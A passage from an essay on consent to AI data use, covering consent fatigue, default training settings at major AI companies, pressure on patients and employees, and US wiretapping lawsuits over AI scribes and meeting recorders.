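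Asking patients once per clinic saves the most time but doesn't account for how much visits differ. A patient who accepted the scribe when she came in with a sprained ankle has not thought about being recorded on subjects such as mental health, about which many of the NYU patients expected to censor themselves. An annual request reminds her that the scribe exists but has the same problem.

The best arrangement is probably a full explanation once a year and whenever the vendor changes what it does with the audio, plus a short reminder at each visit: "The recorder is on. Tell me if you'd like it off." The reminder takes about five seconds, and a patient with something delicate to discuss hears it when she needs it.

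### Ways of asking less

Broad consent replaces many requests with one agreement that covers a described range of future uses. Ana's employer could ask her once, in January, to accept the recording of all team meetings, instead of asking her 920 times. She could consider that one request carefully, but she could no longer judge each use as it comes. How much she loses depends on how the uses are described. If the stated purpose is "to write meeting notes", she knows roughly what will happen. She would hardly know what she had permitted if it were "to improve our services", which could cover almost anything, including training.

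With dynamic consent, Ana can review and change her answers over time, usually on a web page, and the company asks her again when a new use arises. This corrects the main fault of broad consent, because she doesn't have to foresee everything in January. But it works only if she pays attention to each new request, and Ploug and Holm's finding that people read updates even less than original terms suggests she may not. Dynamic consent probably suits a medical study with a few committed volunteers better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

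Ploug and Holm later proposed meta consent, in which people choose in advance how they want others to ask for their consent. Ana might want a separate request for anything about her health, a single broad request for work meetings, and no requests about training, because her answer is always no. This would let her focus on the requests she cares most about, and someone with different worries could choose differently. But she has to choose before she has seen any of the requests. Somebody also has to sort the requests into her categories, and if the company does this, it may file a conversation about her seizures under "work".

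Machine-readable preferences go further by letting a person answer once and having her browser send that answer to every website. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than even the best-designed banners with clearly explained defaults. Most of the gain is saved time. Their participants visited 53 different websites a week, and answering a banner on each, at 7.34 seconds per banner, would take about six and a half minutes, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage. Users give up the ability to treat websites differently, but in the researchers' model even people whose preferences varied were better off. That result may not carry over to AI products, where a single answer would have to cover conversations as different as asking for a recipe and confessing a secret.

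A privacy signal also works only if websites act on it. By 2008 popular browsers already supported P3P, a standard that let software compare a site's privacy policy with the user's wishes. But websites did not have to publish policies in that form, and McDonald and Cranor note that most users were unfamiliar with the technology.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making websites honour such signals for cookies, as part of a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents EU governments, agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that drops this requirement. The Council would instead let websites set cookies without consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page's content. Websites would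 also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Before any of this can become law, the European Parliament must settle its own position and then agree on a text with the Council. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

The privacy group noyb argues that dropping the browser signal will leave Europeans making billions of extra clicks a year. In a joint paper published by Lewiatan (2026), business groups support reducing cookie fatigue but call a central browser mechanism technically outdated and legally inconsistent. The signal would not have brought quick relief in any case, because websites would have had two years to comply and the larger browser makers four, according to PPC Land.

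The Council's version would remove some banners, mainly by removing the choice. People could not use a banner to refuse the six purposes. For everything else, a site could still ask three times a year, even if the person always said no. Rudl reports that the Council takes a similar approach to AI. It would reduce consent fatigue only by letting companies with a "legitimate interest" train on personal data without asking for consent, though people could object.

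Delegated consent lets software judge each request and answer for the person. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes an assistant that learns a user's privacy preferences, answers routine requests itself and passes uncertain or risky ones to her. She can read its reasons and overrule it. Unlike a fixed signal, such an assistant could notice that the supplier's recorder trains on transcripts and stop Ana before she clicked. It could also misread the policy and agree to something she would have refused, so the proposal has it state how confident it is. How uncertain it should be before it interrupts her is an open question, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), which predicts that asking at every step would fail as cookie banners did.

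People seem to prefer delegating within limits they set themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that lets a user approve a bounded range of actions, then applies that approval to later actions within the range. It handled 41.9% of the agents' actions without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. When the tool and a language model differed on whether a prompt was needed, all 16 preferred the tool's decision.

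A person who gives her lawyer power of attorney is bound by what the lawyer signs, because she authorised the lawyer to sign it. Similarly, if software answers consent requests for Ana, its agreement counts as hers only because she earlier chose to rely on it. She needs to understand that choice at least as well as she would have needed to understand the requests. She also needs to know who supplies the software. A lawyer may not normally act for both sides of a contract, but the company that wants Ana's transcripts could easily supply the assistant that answers for her.

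## Whether people are free to refuse

Ana might notice, read and understand a request, and still agree because she feels unable to say no. Valid consent must therefore also be voluntary, but voluntariness can't require freedom from every influence. If a friend's advice or a low price leads Ana to say yes, the agreement is still her own.

### Which kinds of pressure invalidate consent

Coercion most clearly makes consent invalid. If a manager tells Ana that he will fire her unless she lets him record her medical history, her agreement does not give him permission, however well she understands the request. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is coercive when refusing would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. A surgeon who says "You will die without this operation" does not coerce the patient, because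 the danger of refusing comes from the disease.

On this test, whether a proposal is coercive depends on what people have a right to, so people who disagree about rights will also disagree about coercion. Suppose a company offers a chatbot free to anyone who allows training on their conversations and charges everyone else $20 a month. Few people think they have a right to a free chatbot, so this is an ordinary offer. But if an emergency department treated only patients who let an ambient scribe record their visit, it would be threatening to withhold care they have a right to.

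Manipulation gets someone to agree by working around her judgement, for example with a false countdown or a hidden "No" button. A lie about what she is agreeing to invalidates her consent. Consent either permits an act or it doesn't, and a brightly coloured "Yes" button probably leaves it valid, because most people can easily resist it. But the button does give the company less reason to believe that her yes reflects what she wants.

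Bundling means asking someone to agree to several things with a single yes. Bundled consent can still be valid, since someone who buys a house for its garden also agrees to buy its damp cellar. But a single yes is poor evidence that the person accepts each part, especially when the parts could easily be offered separately. European data protection law requires anyone judging whether consent was free to consider whether a company made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service doesn't need.

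People can lose something by refusing even when no one threatens or deceives them. That loss alone doesn't invalidate consent, or dying patients could never validly agree to surgery. The source of the loss matters more. If Ana turns off memory and the chatbot forgets her epilepsy, that loss is part of refusing memory. But if she turns off training and the company removes the chatbot's link to her email, the company has chosen to attach that loss to her refusal.

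### Anthropic's change of terms

Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic did not train its models on a user's conversations by default. It did so only if the user explicitly opted in or reported them, for instance through the feedback buttons, or if its systems flagged them for safety review.

Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans on 28 August 2025 (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Business, government and education customers kept their old arrangements. When signing up, new users would choose whether to allow training on their chats, and existing users would see a pop-up with a switch. The switch was already on, according to the news report *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Users who accepted the terms without turning it off allowed Anthropic to train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed.

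According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company first gave existing users until 28 September to choose whether to allow training, then moved the deadline to 8 October. After that, they could not keep using Claude without choosing. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep her new and resumed chats for five years, about 60 times as long as its existing 30-day limit. If she refused, the 30-day limit would still apply.

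Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used" and told users that they were always in control of the setting. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, also noted that Anthropic might still process flagged or reported conversations after a user opted out.

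Anthropic's description is partly right. In a pure opt-out system, silence counts as consent, whereas existing users who ignored the window eventually had to answer it or stop using Claude. But accepting the new terms counted as consent, and users had to accept them anyway to keep using Claude. Users could already opt in under the old rule, so the change mainly affected people who paid no attention, who had been excluded from training by default and were now included. Wheeler's description therefore fits better. It also matches a later policy clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, that allows Anthropic to train on conversations "unless you opt out through your account settings".

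None of this was coercion. Users could turn the switch off and keep using Claude, and if they did, their data was even stored for less time. The deadline forced them to choose, but they had almost six weeks, and making people choose is fairer than treating silence as agreement.

Anthropic bundled permission to train on chats with permission to store them for five years, so a user who was happy to help train Claude could not also have her chats deleted within a month. Anthropic said longer storage would support model development and safety work, but some people who accepted training may still have disliked the storage.

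The preselected switch is the most serious problem. Suppose Ana reads the window, thinks about it and leaves the switch on. Her consent is valid. Her colleague wants to get back to work and presses "Accept" without seeing the switch. He has not consented, because he doesn't know he is giving permission, but the company records the same answer for both of them. Anthropic was already requiring everyone to make a selection, so it could have offered "Yes" and "No" with neither preselected. The preselection seems to have added only the agreement of people who hadn't really decided.

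### The settings in late 2026

Anthropic was joining a common practice. On 2 December 2026, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker* listed 15 of the 27 AI tools it tracks as training on users' data by default. The table shows the rules for personal accounts with five large developers.

| Company and product | If the user does nothing | How she can refuse | What may continue after she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
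| OpenAI, ChatGPT | It trains on her chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Training on a whole conversation if she rates a reply |
| Google, Gemini | It trains on her chats | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Use of her recent chats if she sends feedback |
| Meta, Meta AI | It trains on her chats and public posts | Send an objection form, in some regions | Use of other people's public posts about her |
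| Microsoft, Copilot | It trains on her text and voice chats, with some exceptions | Turn off one switch for text and one for voice | Use of her chats for other product improvements |
| Anthropic, Claude | It trains on her chats if she leaves the switch on | Turn off the model improvement setting | Training on chats that its systems flag for safety |

A ChatGPT user gives up little by refusing to let OpenAI train on her conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, she keeps her chat history, and her choice applies to her account on both web and mobile. But voice mode and Codex, the company's coding agent, have separate controls, so she may wrongly think she has refused everything. OpenAI may also train on sessions in a special access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if she has refused.

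Gemini users give up more by refusing. In March 2025, Google had the activity setting on by default for adults. Under its July 2026 rules, if a user turns the setting off, her future chats are no longer saved to her history, and she loses Google's AI agent Spark and Gemini's connection to Google Workspace, which includes her email and documents. Google offers temporary chats that it doesn't train on, but these don't help someone who wants Gemini to work with her email every day.

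An agent may well need a saved record of its tasks, but the company doesn't necessarily need to use that record to train models for other people. Microsoft tells Copilot users that they can refuse training and keep personalisation, so at least one large company has separated the two. Someone who knows about Google's arrangement can probably still give valid consent, since nobody has a right to Spark. But she may leave the setting on only because she wants the agent.

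Meta's users have the fewest options. Meta says it trains on people's interactions with its AI but doesn't mention any way to refuse. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?*, a tracker last checked in June 2026, reports that people can object through a form in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil. Elsewhere, a person who objects can stop using Meta AI and stop posting publicly.

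Microsoft doesn't train on data from several groups, including minors, people who aren't signed in and users in six countries, among them Brazil and South Korea. The tracker AI Policy Log lists Copilot as not training on user data by default, which contradicts Microsoft's account of the consumer version. The listing may refer to the business version.

Business customers usually get better terms than individuals. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they opt in, while individuals on personal plans have to opt out. Business data often contains other people's secrets, which is a good reason to be careful with it, but many personal chats contain them too. A large customer can also have lawyers review the contract and can switch to another provider. This suggests that bargaining power partly determines whose permission a company has to ask for before training on their data.

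### Why people keep the default

People keep a default for several reasons, and each has different consequences for consent. One is inertia, as when Ana knows that she could switch training off but never gets round to it, which suggests that she doesn't mind much. Another is that people read a default as a recommendation. This is often sensible when an expert has chosen the default for their benefit, but a company that gains from training is a less reliable adviser. The third is inattention. Someone who has never noticed the setting hasn't made a decision about it, so leaving it alone can't count as agreement.

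Experiments have found that defaults have large effects on whether people agree. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had taken an online health survey whether the researchers could notify them about more surveys. 48.2% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, and 96.3% agreed when they had to tick a box to avoid being notified. The wording also changed from "Notify me" to "Do NOT notify me", which accounts for some of the gap.

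Defaults also affect bigger decisions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Of these employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of earlier recruits with similar lengths of service who had to sign up themselves.

Opt-in rates can also underestimate how many people are willing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine choosing whether to become organ donors. Only 42% agreed when they had to opt in, while 82% stayed in when they had to opt out. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate, which was much closer to the opt-out rate.

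AI training may be different from organ donation, which saves lives and takes nothing from the donor while she is alive. Very few of the German Meta users in noyb's survey wanted the company to use their data for AI. Even allowing for noyb's opposition to Meta's plans, this is a good reason not to assume that most silent users are willing.

Malki and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how much inattention matters. About a quarter of the participants who knew they could opt out of training had done so, but they made up only 7% of all participants. If the others had known and opted out at the same rate, the total would have been more than three times as high. The true increase might be smaller, because people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the setting. Inattention therefore probably explains why many participants had not opted out, but it is by no means the only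 reason, since most of those who knew they could had left training on.

A company that opts users in by default could learn much more about whether they agree by showing a random sample of them equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons, with neither selected in advance. The default would look reasonable if 80% chose yes, but if only 20% did, the company could hardly claim that its other users had agreed.

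### The developers' case for training by default

AI companies argue that training on real conversations makes models better for everyone. OpenAI says it improves accuracy, general capability and safety. Anthropic told users that their data would help Claude with coding and reasoning, and make its systems better at detecting harmful content without flagging harmless conversations. Microsoft argues that more diverse conversations help its models serve different regions, languages and cultures.

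Data from volunteers could be a poor substitute for data from all users, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. Let p be the share of users who take part, m₁ the average of some feature among them and m₀ the average among those who don't. The average over all users is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and the average among participants differs from this by (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). Suppose that 5% of participants' chats concern health, compared with 15% of other people's. If only 20% of users take part, health chats make up 5% of the training data but 13% of all chats, a shortfall of 8 percentage points. If 90% take part, with the same gap between the groups, the shortfall is only 1 point.

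This is a real advantage of defaults, and it may be greatest for the private subjects on which people most need good answers. But medical researchers have the same problem, since people who volunteer for trials often differ from other patients. They recruit more widely and adjust their statistics, but they are not allowed to enrol everyone who fails to return a form. AI developers can also pay people to contribute, or give more weight to the kinds of conversation that volunteers rarely have. Neither method works perfectly, but companies already accept some gaps in their data. Microsoft, for example, leaves out whole countries despite its argument about diversity.

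The safety argument mostly supports studying flagged conversations without asking, rather than using everyone's chats by default, because people who misuse a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer theirs. Anthropic already studies flagged conversations even when users have opted out, as it explains in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Developers also need harmless chats to reduce false alarms, but volunteers could supply many of those.

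*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested how consent changes training data. Participants responded to offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told only some participants that their decisions would train an AI. They also varied whether participants could opt in and whether they could read about how the AI would use their data with future participants.

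In an experiment by Treiman and colleagues, most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information about the training. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed disclosures led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

These results weaken the developers' argument about volunteers, because asking people to opt in neither drove most of them away nor changed the behaviour of those who agreed without reading. But choices in a money game reveal little about a person, and many more people might refuse to share chats about their health or marriage. The experiment also can't settle the matter because when most people take part, 1 − p in the formula is small, so volunteers will look representative even if those who refuse are very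 different.

The effect of reading is also uncertain, because people in the first experiment chose whether to read. The information may have made them fairer, or people who cared about fairness may have been more curious about it. An earlier study by the same team, described in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, reduces this uncertainty a little. In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, players who had been told that they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair split, even when it cost them money. Knowing about training can therefore change behaviour, but the later study suggests that a notice has no effect if nobody reads it.

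A developer might argue for using people's data in training by default because people behave more naturally when they don't think about training. This would be an uncomfortable argument, since the data would be more natural because people hadn't understood what the company was doing, and some of them would have acted differently if they had. William Spence, a surgeon, similarly got a more convenient decision from his patient Jerry Canterbury by not telling him about the risk of paralysis. If a developer wants to know how people behave when nobody is learning from them, it may be unable to find out with their informed consent.

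### Refusing someone you depend on

Refusing an AI scribe is harder than refusing a switch on a screen in private, because the patient has to refuse her own doctor, who may be about to examine her or decide whether to renew a prescription. The doctor also benefits if the patient agrees, because the scribe saves typing. Even without a threat, the patient can worry that objecting will annoy the doctor. This may be one reason so few patients refuse a scribe in real clinics, even when they would rather do without it.

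Patients can give valid consent while depending on their doctors, as they do when they agree to surgery. But dependence makes a quick yes weaker evidence that the patient is willing. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, when a potential research participant depends on the physician, someone independent of that relationship should ask for consent. A clinic could similarly let patients accept or decline an AI note-taking tool on the check-in form, which would state plainly that the doctor will write the notes herself if they decline. The doctor could still answer patients' questions about the tool.

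Employees usually have more to lose by refusing. If Ana's manager starts a recorder and asks whether anyone minds, she has to object in front of the person who decides her pay. He may be willing to switch it off, but she can't be sure, and objecting makes her look as if she has something to hide. In guidance from 2020, European data protection authorities said that for this reason employees' consent is unlikely to be free, and that employers should normally rely on another legal ground.

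The employer's choice of product may then matter more than anything Ana clicks. AI Policy Log lists the transcription service Otter.ai as training on user data by default and Zoom's AI as not doing so. If a company picks a recorder that doesn't train on user data, and keeps it off in meetings about health or discipline, its staff don't have to refuse, which they might not dare to do.

Meta gave its employees very little opportunity to refuse. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. The company argued that agents meant to use computers must learn from real examples of people using computers. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the plan (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta then let employees pause the collection for up to 30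 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale thought it unlikely that the company would grant every request (2026, *'We have heard your concerns'*).

A right to pause the logging is useful to an employee who wants to check her bank account at lunch. But an employee who objected to the whole programme would have needed 16 half-hour pauses in a row to avoid being logged during an eight-hour day, if Meta allowed it. A right to ask for an exemption does not guarantee one. Merely putting up with the logging could not count as consent, even if an employee understood every detail.

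Meta suspended the programme by September, after the protests and an internal leak that exposed the collected information across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). It isn't clear how much the protests contributed compared with the leak. Still, employees who can't safely refuse alone may be able to refuse together, because a manager can't easily hold an objection against 1,500 people who share it.

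Some people who contribute training data have no one to say no to. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked on AI, campaigned about it or supplied data for it. One, whom they call Sabrina, is a volunteer moderator on a platform that supplies text for training language models. She knows about the training and dislikes it, but she can stop contributing only by leaving a community that means a lot to her. She told the researchers that her continued work should not count as consent.

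The volunteer has not given permission for the platform to use her contributions as training data, whether or not anyone has coerced her. She has put up with it, much like the child who submits to a spanking in Faden and Beauchamp's example. On Wertheimer's test, coercion would depend on whether she has a right to take part in the community without supplying training data. The platform could say that it owns the site and may set the terms, while she could answer that volunteers like her built much of its value before anyone mentioned AI.

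Another of the 12 interviewees, Falen, labels mental health sessions for an AI company that hired her for her clinical expertise. She is glad to help train its model. When she finds a session too distressing, she can turn it down without losing her job, and the company gives her a different one. Ajmani and colleagues offer this as an example of willing contribution, though twelve interviews can't show how common such arrangements are.

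## People who are recorded without being asked

However freely someone agrees to be recorded, they agree only for themselves, because consent waives a right and one adult can't normally waive another's. But most recordings capture more than one person. Suppose Ana wears a pendant that transcribes her conversations, and she has lunch with her sister Lena and Lena's seven-year-old son, Max. They talk about the sisters' father, who has started drinking again. Ana bought the pendant and accepted its terms, but Lena, Max and the father haven't agreed to anything.

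Lena chose to speak, but only to Ana and Max, and Ana could easily ask her about the pendant. The recording contains facts about Lena's father but none of his words, and he may never learn that it exists. Max is at the table but too young to give valid consent, so his mother has to decide for him. The pendant may also record strangers at the next table, whom Ana will never meet again.

### Whose agreement the law requires

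American recording laws mostly protect people in Lena's position, but how well depends on the state. Under a one-party rule, anyone taking part in a conversation may record it without telling the others. Federal law and most states, including New York and Texas, follow this rule. Under an all-party rule, everyone has to consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists nine all-party states: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Federal law does not override their stricter rules.

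The one-party rule protects people less than its name suggests, because the one person who has to agree is usually the one who wants the recording. The rule bars outsiders from listening in, but it doesn't protect Lena. It helps people who need evidence of threats or harassment, since the person responsible is unlikely to agree to being recorded.

An all-party consent rule is much harder to satisfy. If each of eight people in a meeting has a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. One objector can stop the recording for the other seven, which is a real but modest loss, since they can still take notes.

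In New York, where Lawrence and colleagues ran their survey, a doctor's agreement can satisfy the recording rule even if the patient doesn't know about the scribe. In California, CTRC tells clinics to get explicit consent from everyone in the room at every visit. A daughter who comes to help her mother remember the doctor's advice has to agree too. But CTRC's suggested chart entry mentions only the patient, so a clinic could copy it exactly and still have no record that anyone asked the daughter.

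### When a tool becomes an eavesdropper

Companies that make AI recorders often argue that their software is a tool, like a tape recorder, used by someone who was entitled to hear the conversation, and that the companies themselves are not listening to anyone. Much of the litigation in California is about whether this is true.

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids tapping a telephone line and learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Section 632 forbids eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. People who take part in a conversation cannot violate section 631 by listening to it, so a company's liability under that section may depend on whether it counts as an outsider.

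The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes two older cases that judges often start from. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to others. He had not broken section 631, because the other speaker knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a case against the listener.

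An AI vendor resembles both the tape recorder in the first case and the hidden listener in the second. Some judges treat the vendor as an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others apply a capability test, under which the vendor is an outsider if it could do so, whether or not it does.

The best-known AI ruling on the capability test came in *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of large companies and say that Google's call-centre software wiretapped them. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, the court dismissed the first complaint, which concerned a call to Verizon, but allowed Ambriz to amend it. The new complaint added calls to other companies. Google replied that it was only a service provider to businesses such as Home Depot and Hulu, and that nobody had alleged it used the calls for itself.

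In February 2025 Judge Lin let the case continue. She ruled that Google's terms of service made it plausible that the company had the "technological capability" to use the data, as MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reports. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the ruling did not find that Google had broken the law. The dispute was apparently still at this stage in September 2026, when Google was asking a court to dismiss a third amended complaint about the same software, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

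The capability test makes sense if the secret listening is itself the wrong. The judges in *Ribas* did not ask what the listener planned to do with the conversation. But the test is very broad. Almost any company that processes speech on its own servers could study it, so a vendor that promises not to, and keeps its promise, might still count as an eavesdropper. A caller deciding what to say would probably care more about what the company does than about what it could do, but she has no way of checking whether it keeps its promises.

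Other courts have been less receptive to these claims. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case about AI that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics, because the federal wiretap law exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the AI analysis was part of the telephone service the provider sold. A company may therefore be safer under federal law if listening is its main product, even though callers are no better informed about it.

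A ruling for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor may also narrow California's law, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026). The ruling went further than *Ambriz* because the judge granted summary judgment, which decides claims on the evidence without a trial.

### Recorders in meetings

Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins online meetings as a visible extra participant. Four lawsuits filed in August and September 2025, now combined as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, allege that it records people without their consent and that the company trains its models on what they say. According to the complaint described in eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, the notetaker may ask the host for permission, but only if the host has no Otter.ai account,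 and it never asks anyone else. Users can have an email sent to the other participants beforehand.

A visible notetaker gives people a chance to object, but staying in the meeting is weak evidence that they agree. An employee can't easily walk out of a meeting with her manager. She also can't tell from a new name in the participant list that the notetaker's provider will train on her words. The software can also attend without the person who authorised it. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes how Otter.ai, once connected to a user's calendar, joins meetings automatically, including ones the user has declined. When that happens, there may be nobody in the meeting who has agreed to the recording.

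In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretapping claims against Otter.ai to proceed, along with a claim under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Otter.ai had argued that it merely served the account holder. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible, on the facts alleged, that Otter.ai kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. The decision was another ruling on a motion to dismiss, although Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) presents it as a finding that the company was an eavesdropper.

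Several plaintiffs failed to show that they could reasonably have expected privacy. Judge Lee required them to give details of what the conversation was about, not just call it "private" or "sensitive". To sue a company for recording her talking about her epilepsy, someone like Ana may therefore have to describe the conversation in a public document.

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, is a lawsuit about consent when people get no notice. Granola's software takes sound directly from a user's microphone and speakers, so nothing appears in the meeting. The plaintiff never used Granola and says someone else's copy captured her calls. She quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola says it transcribes without saving audio. It also offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify the others, but the user has to switch them on.

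If these allegations are true, the fact that the other participants kept talking does not show that they consented. Training raises the same problem. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), Granola uses anonymised meeting data on some plans to improve its models unless the user opts out, and participants without accounts have no setting to change. The user therefore decides whether the other participants' words are used for training, though they may have wanted the opposite.

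The federal claim may still fail, because one party, the Granola user, agreed to the recording. Under federal law, that consent is not enough if the recording was made in order to commit a crime or another wrong. But Barnes & Thornburg point out that the federal appeals court covering California requires a purpose beyond the recording itself. Bleicher and Landis mention no ruling in their October 2026 review of the case.

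### A call to a restaurant

Even people who know they are being recorded may not know who is recording them. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman says she called a Chipotle restaurant and was told the call would be recorded. She alleges that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed her order, collected her name and card details, and kept the information to improve the company's models. The case is in a California state court, and in October her claims too were still allegations.

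If the plaintiff stayed on the line after the warning, she arguably agreed to let Chipotle record her. But consent covers only a particular party and purpose, so a customer who lets Chipotle record an order has not obviously agreed to let another company learn from it. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) note in *The Wave Continues to Build* that the case also relies partly on a section of the California law that covers recordings of mobile and cordless calls whether or not they are confidential. The plaintiff may therefore not have to prove that her order was private.

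### Whether recording is a harm in itself

In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google switched on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default and without their knowledge, letting its Gemini model analyse private messages. In July 2026 the court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. They had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They also could not seek an order to stop the practice, because they could turn the features off themselves. They have since filed an amended complaint.

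Letting an account holder turn a feature off is a fair answer to her if she knows about the option, but it doesn't help the people who write to her. If Lena emails Ana about their father, Lena can't change the settings in Ana's account.

The judge in the Otter.ai case, by contrast, accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping a private conversation without consent could be an injury. The two rulings are compatible, because the Otter.ai plaintiffs could point to a recorded conversation, while the Gmail users had shown only that the software could read their messages. Federal appeals judges took a similarly narrow view of harm in *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 case about routine website tracking. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts that case with *Ambriz*. These rulings don't settle whether the companies wronged anyone, because people can be wronged without being injured.

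### Patients who learn from their charts

Jose Saucedo says he learned only from reading his notes that his July 2025 appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had been recorded. His lawsuit alleges that the software, an AI scribe made by Abridge, sent the audio to the company's servers, where employees could review it. According to the complaint described by KPBS (2025), the software also added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", when nobody had asked them.

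If Saucedo is right, the clinic had a written record of consent that was never given. That would be a more serious failure than a badly explained request, because the false entry would also mislead anyone who later checked whether the clinic had followed its rules. Ticking a box, even by habit, reminds a doctor that there was something to ask, and software that writes the entry automatically removes that reminder. An entry that software can produce without an answer from the patient should therefore not count as evidence of consent.

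Sharp declined to comment on the case but said that safety and privacy were its priorities, according to ArcaMax. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to the suit, so the total would be large if the court let Saucedo represent many other patients. The case was still at the allegation stage when Farley and Saladrigas discussed it in May 2026. In April 2026, patients brought similar claims against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). In Pennsylvania, another all-party state, a suit reported in November 2026 also challenges health providers' use of AI under the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

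### Children whose parents decide

A parent of two children has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over its use of the same scribe, Abridge. Van Alstin reported the case in November 2026 in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The parent says nobody mentioned the recorder, although the children's care included mental health treatment. The suit also alleges that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents to let Abridge use the conversations to improve its products, and that it sometimes didn't tell them about the training at all.

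The hospital disputes the allegations and says its tools comply with health privacy law. It is safer to treat the case as a proposed class action. Van Alstin writes that it already has class-action status, but courts rarely grant this so soon after a suit begins. Bloomberg Government does not list Ohio among the states where every party to a conversation must consent to recording. If the clinician's consent alone satisfies Ohio's recording rule, the family may need to rely on other duties, such as medical confidentiality.

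Recording a child's appointment raises the question of what a parent's consent can cover, which doesn't arise with an adult patient. The parent decides for herself about her own remarks, which may be about her marriage or her drinking, and for the child about everything else.

A parent may consent as freely as she likes to the use of her own remarks. Her authority over her child's words is narrower, because she holds it for the child's sake. It easily covers an AI scribe that helps the doctor keep accurate notes, but it is harder to see how it covers training, from which the child gains almost nothing. Parents do make small sacrifices on a child's behalf, such as letting him appear in a school photograph, so a parent might reasonably allow training on a visit about a sore throat. Allowing it on a session about self-harm would be harder to justify.

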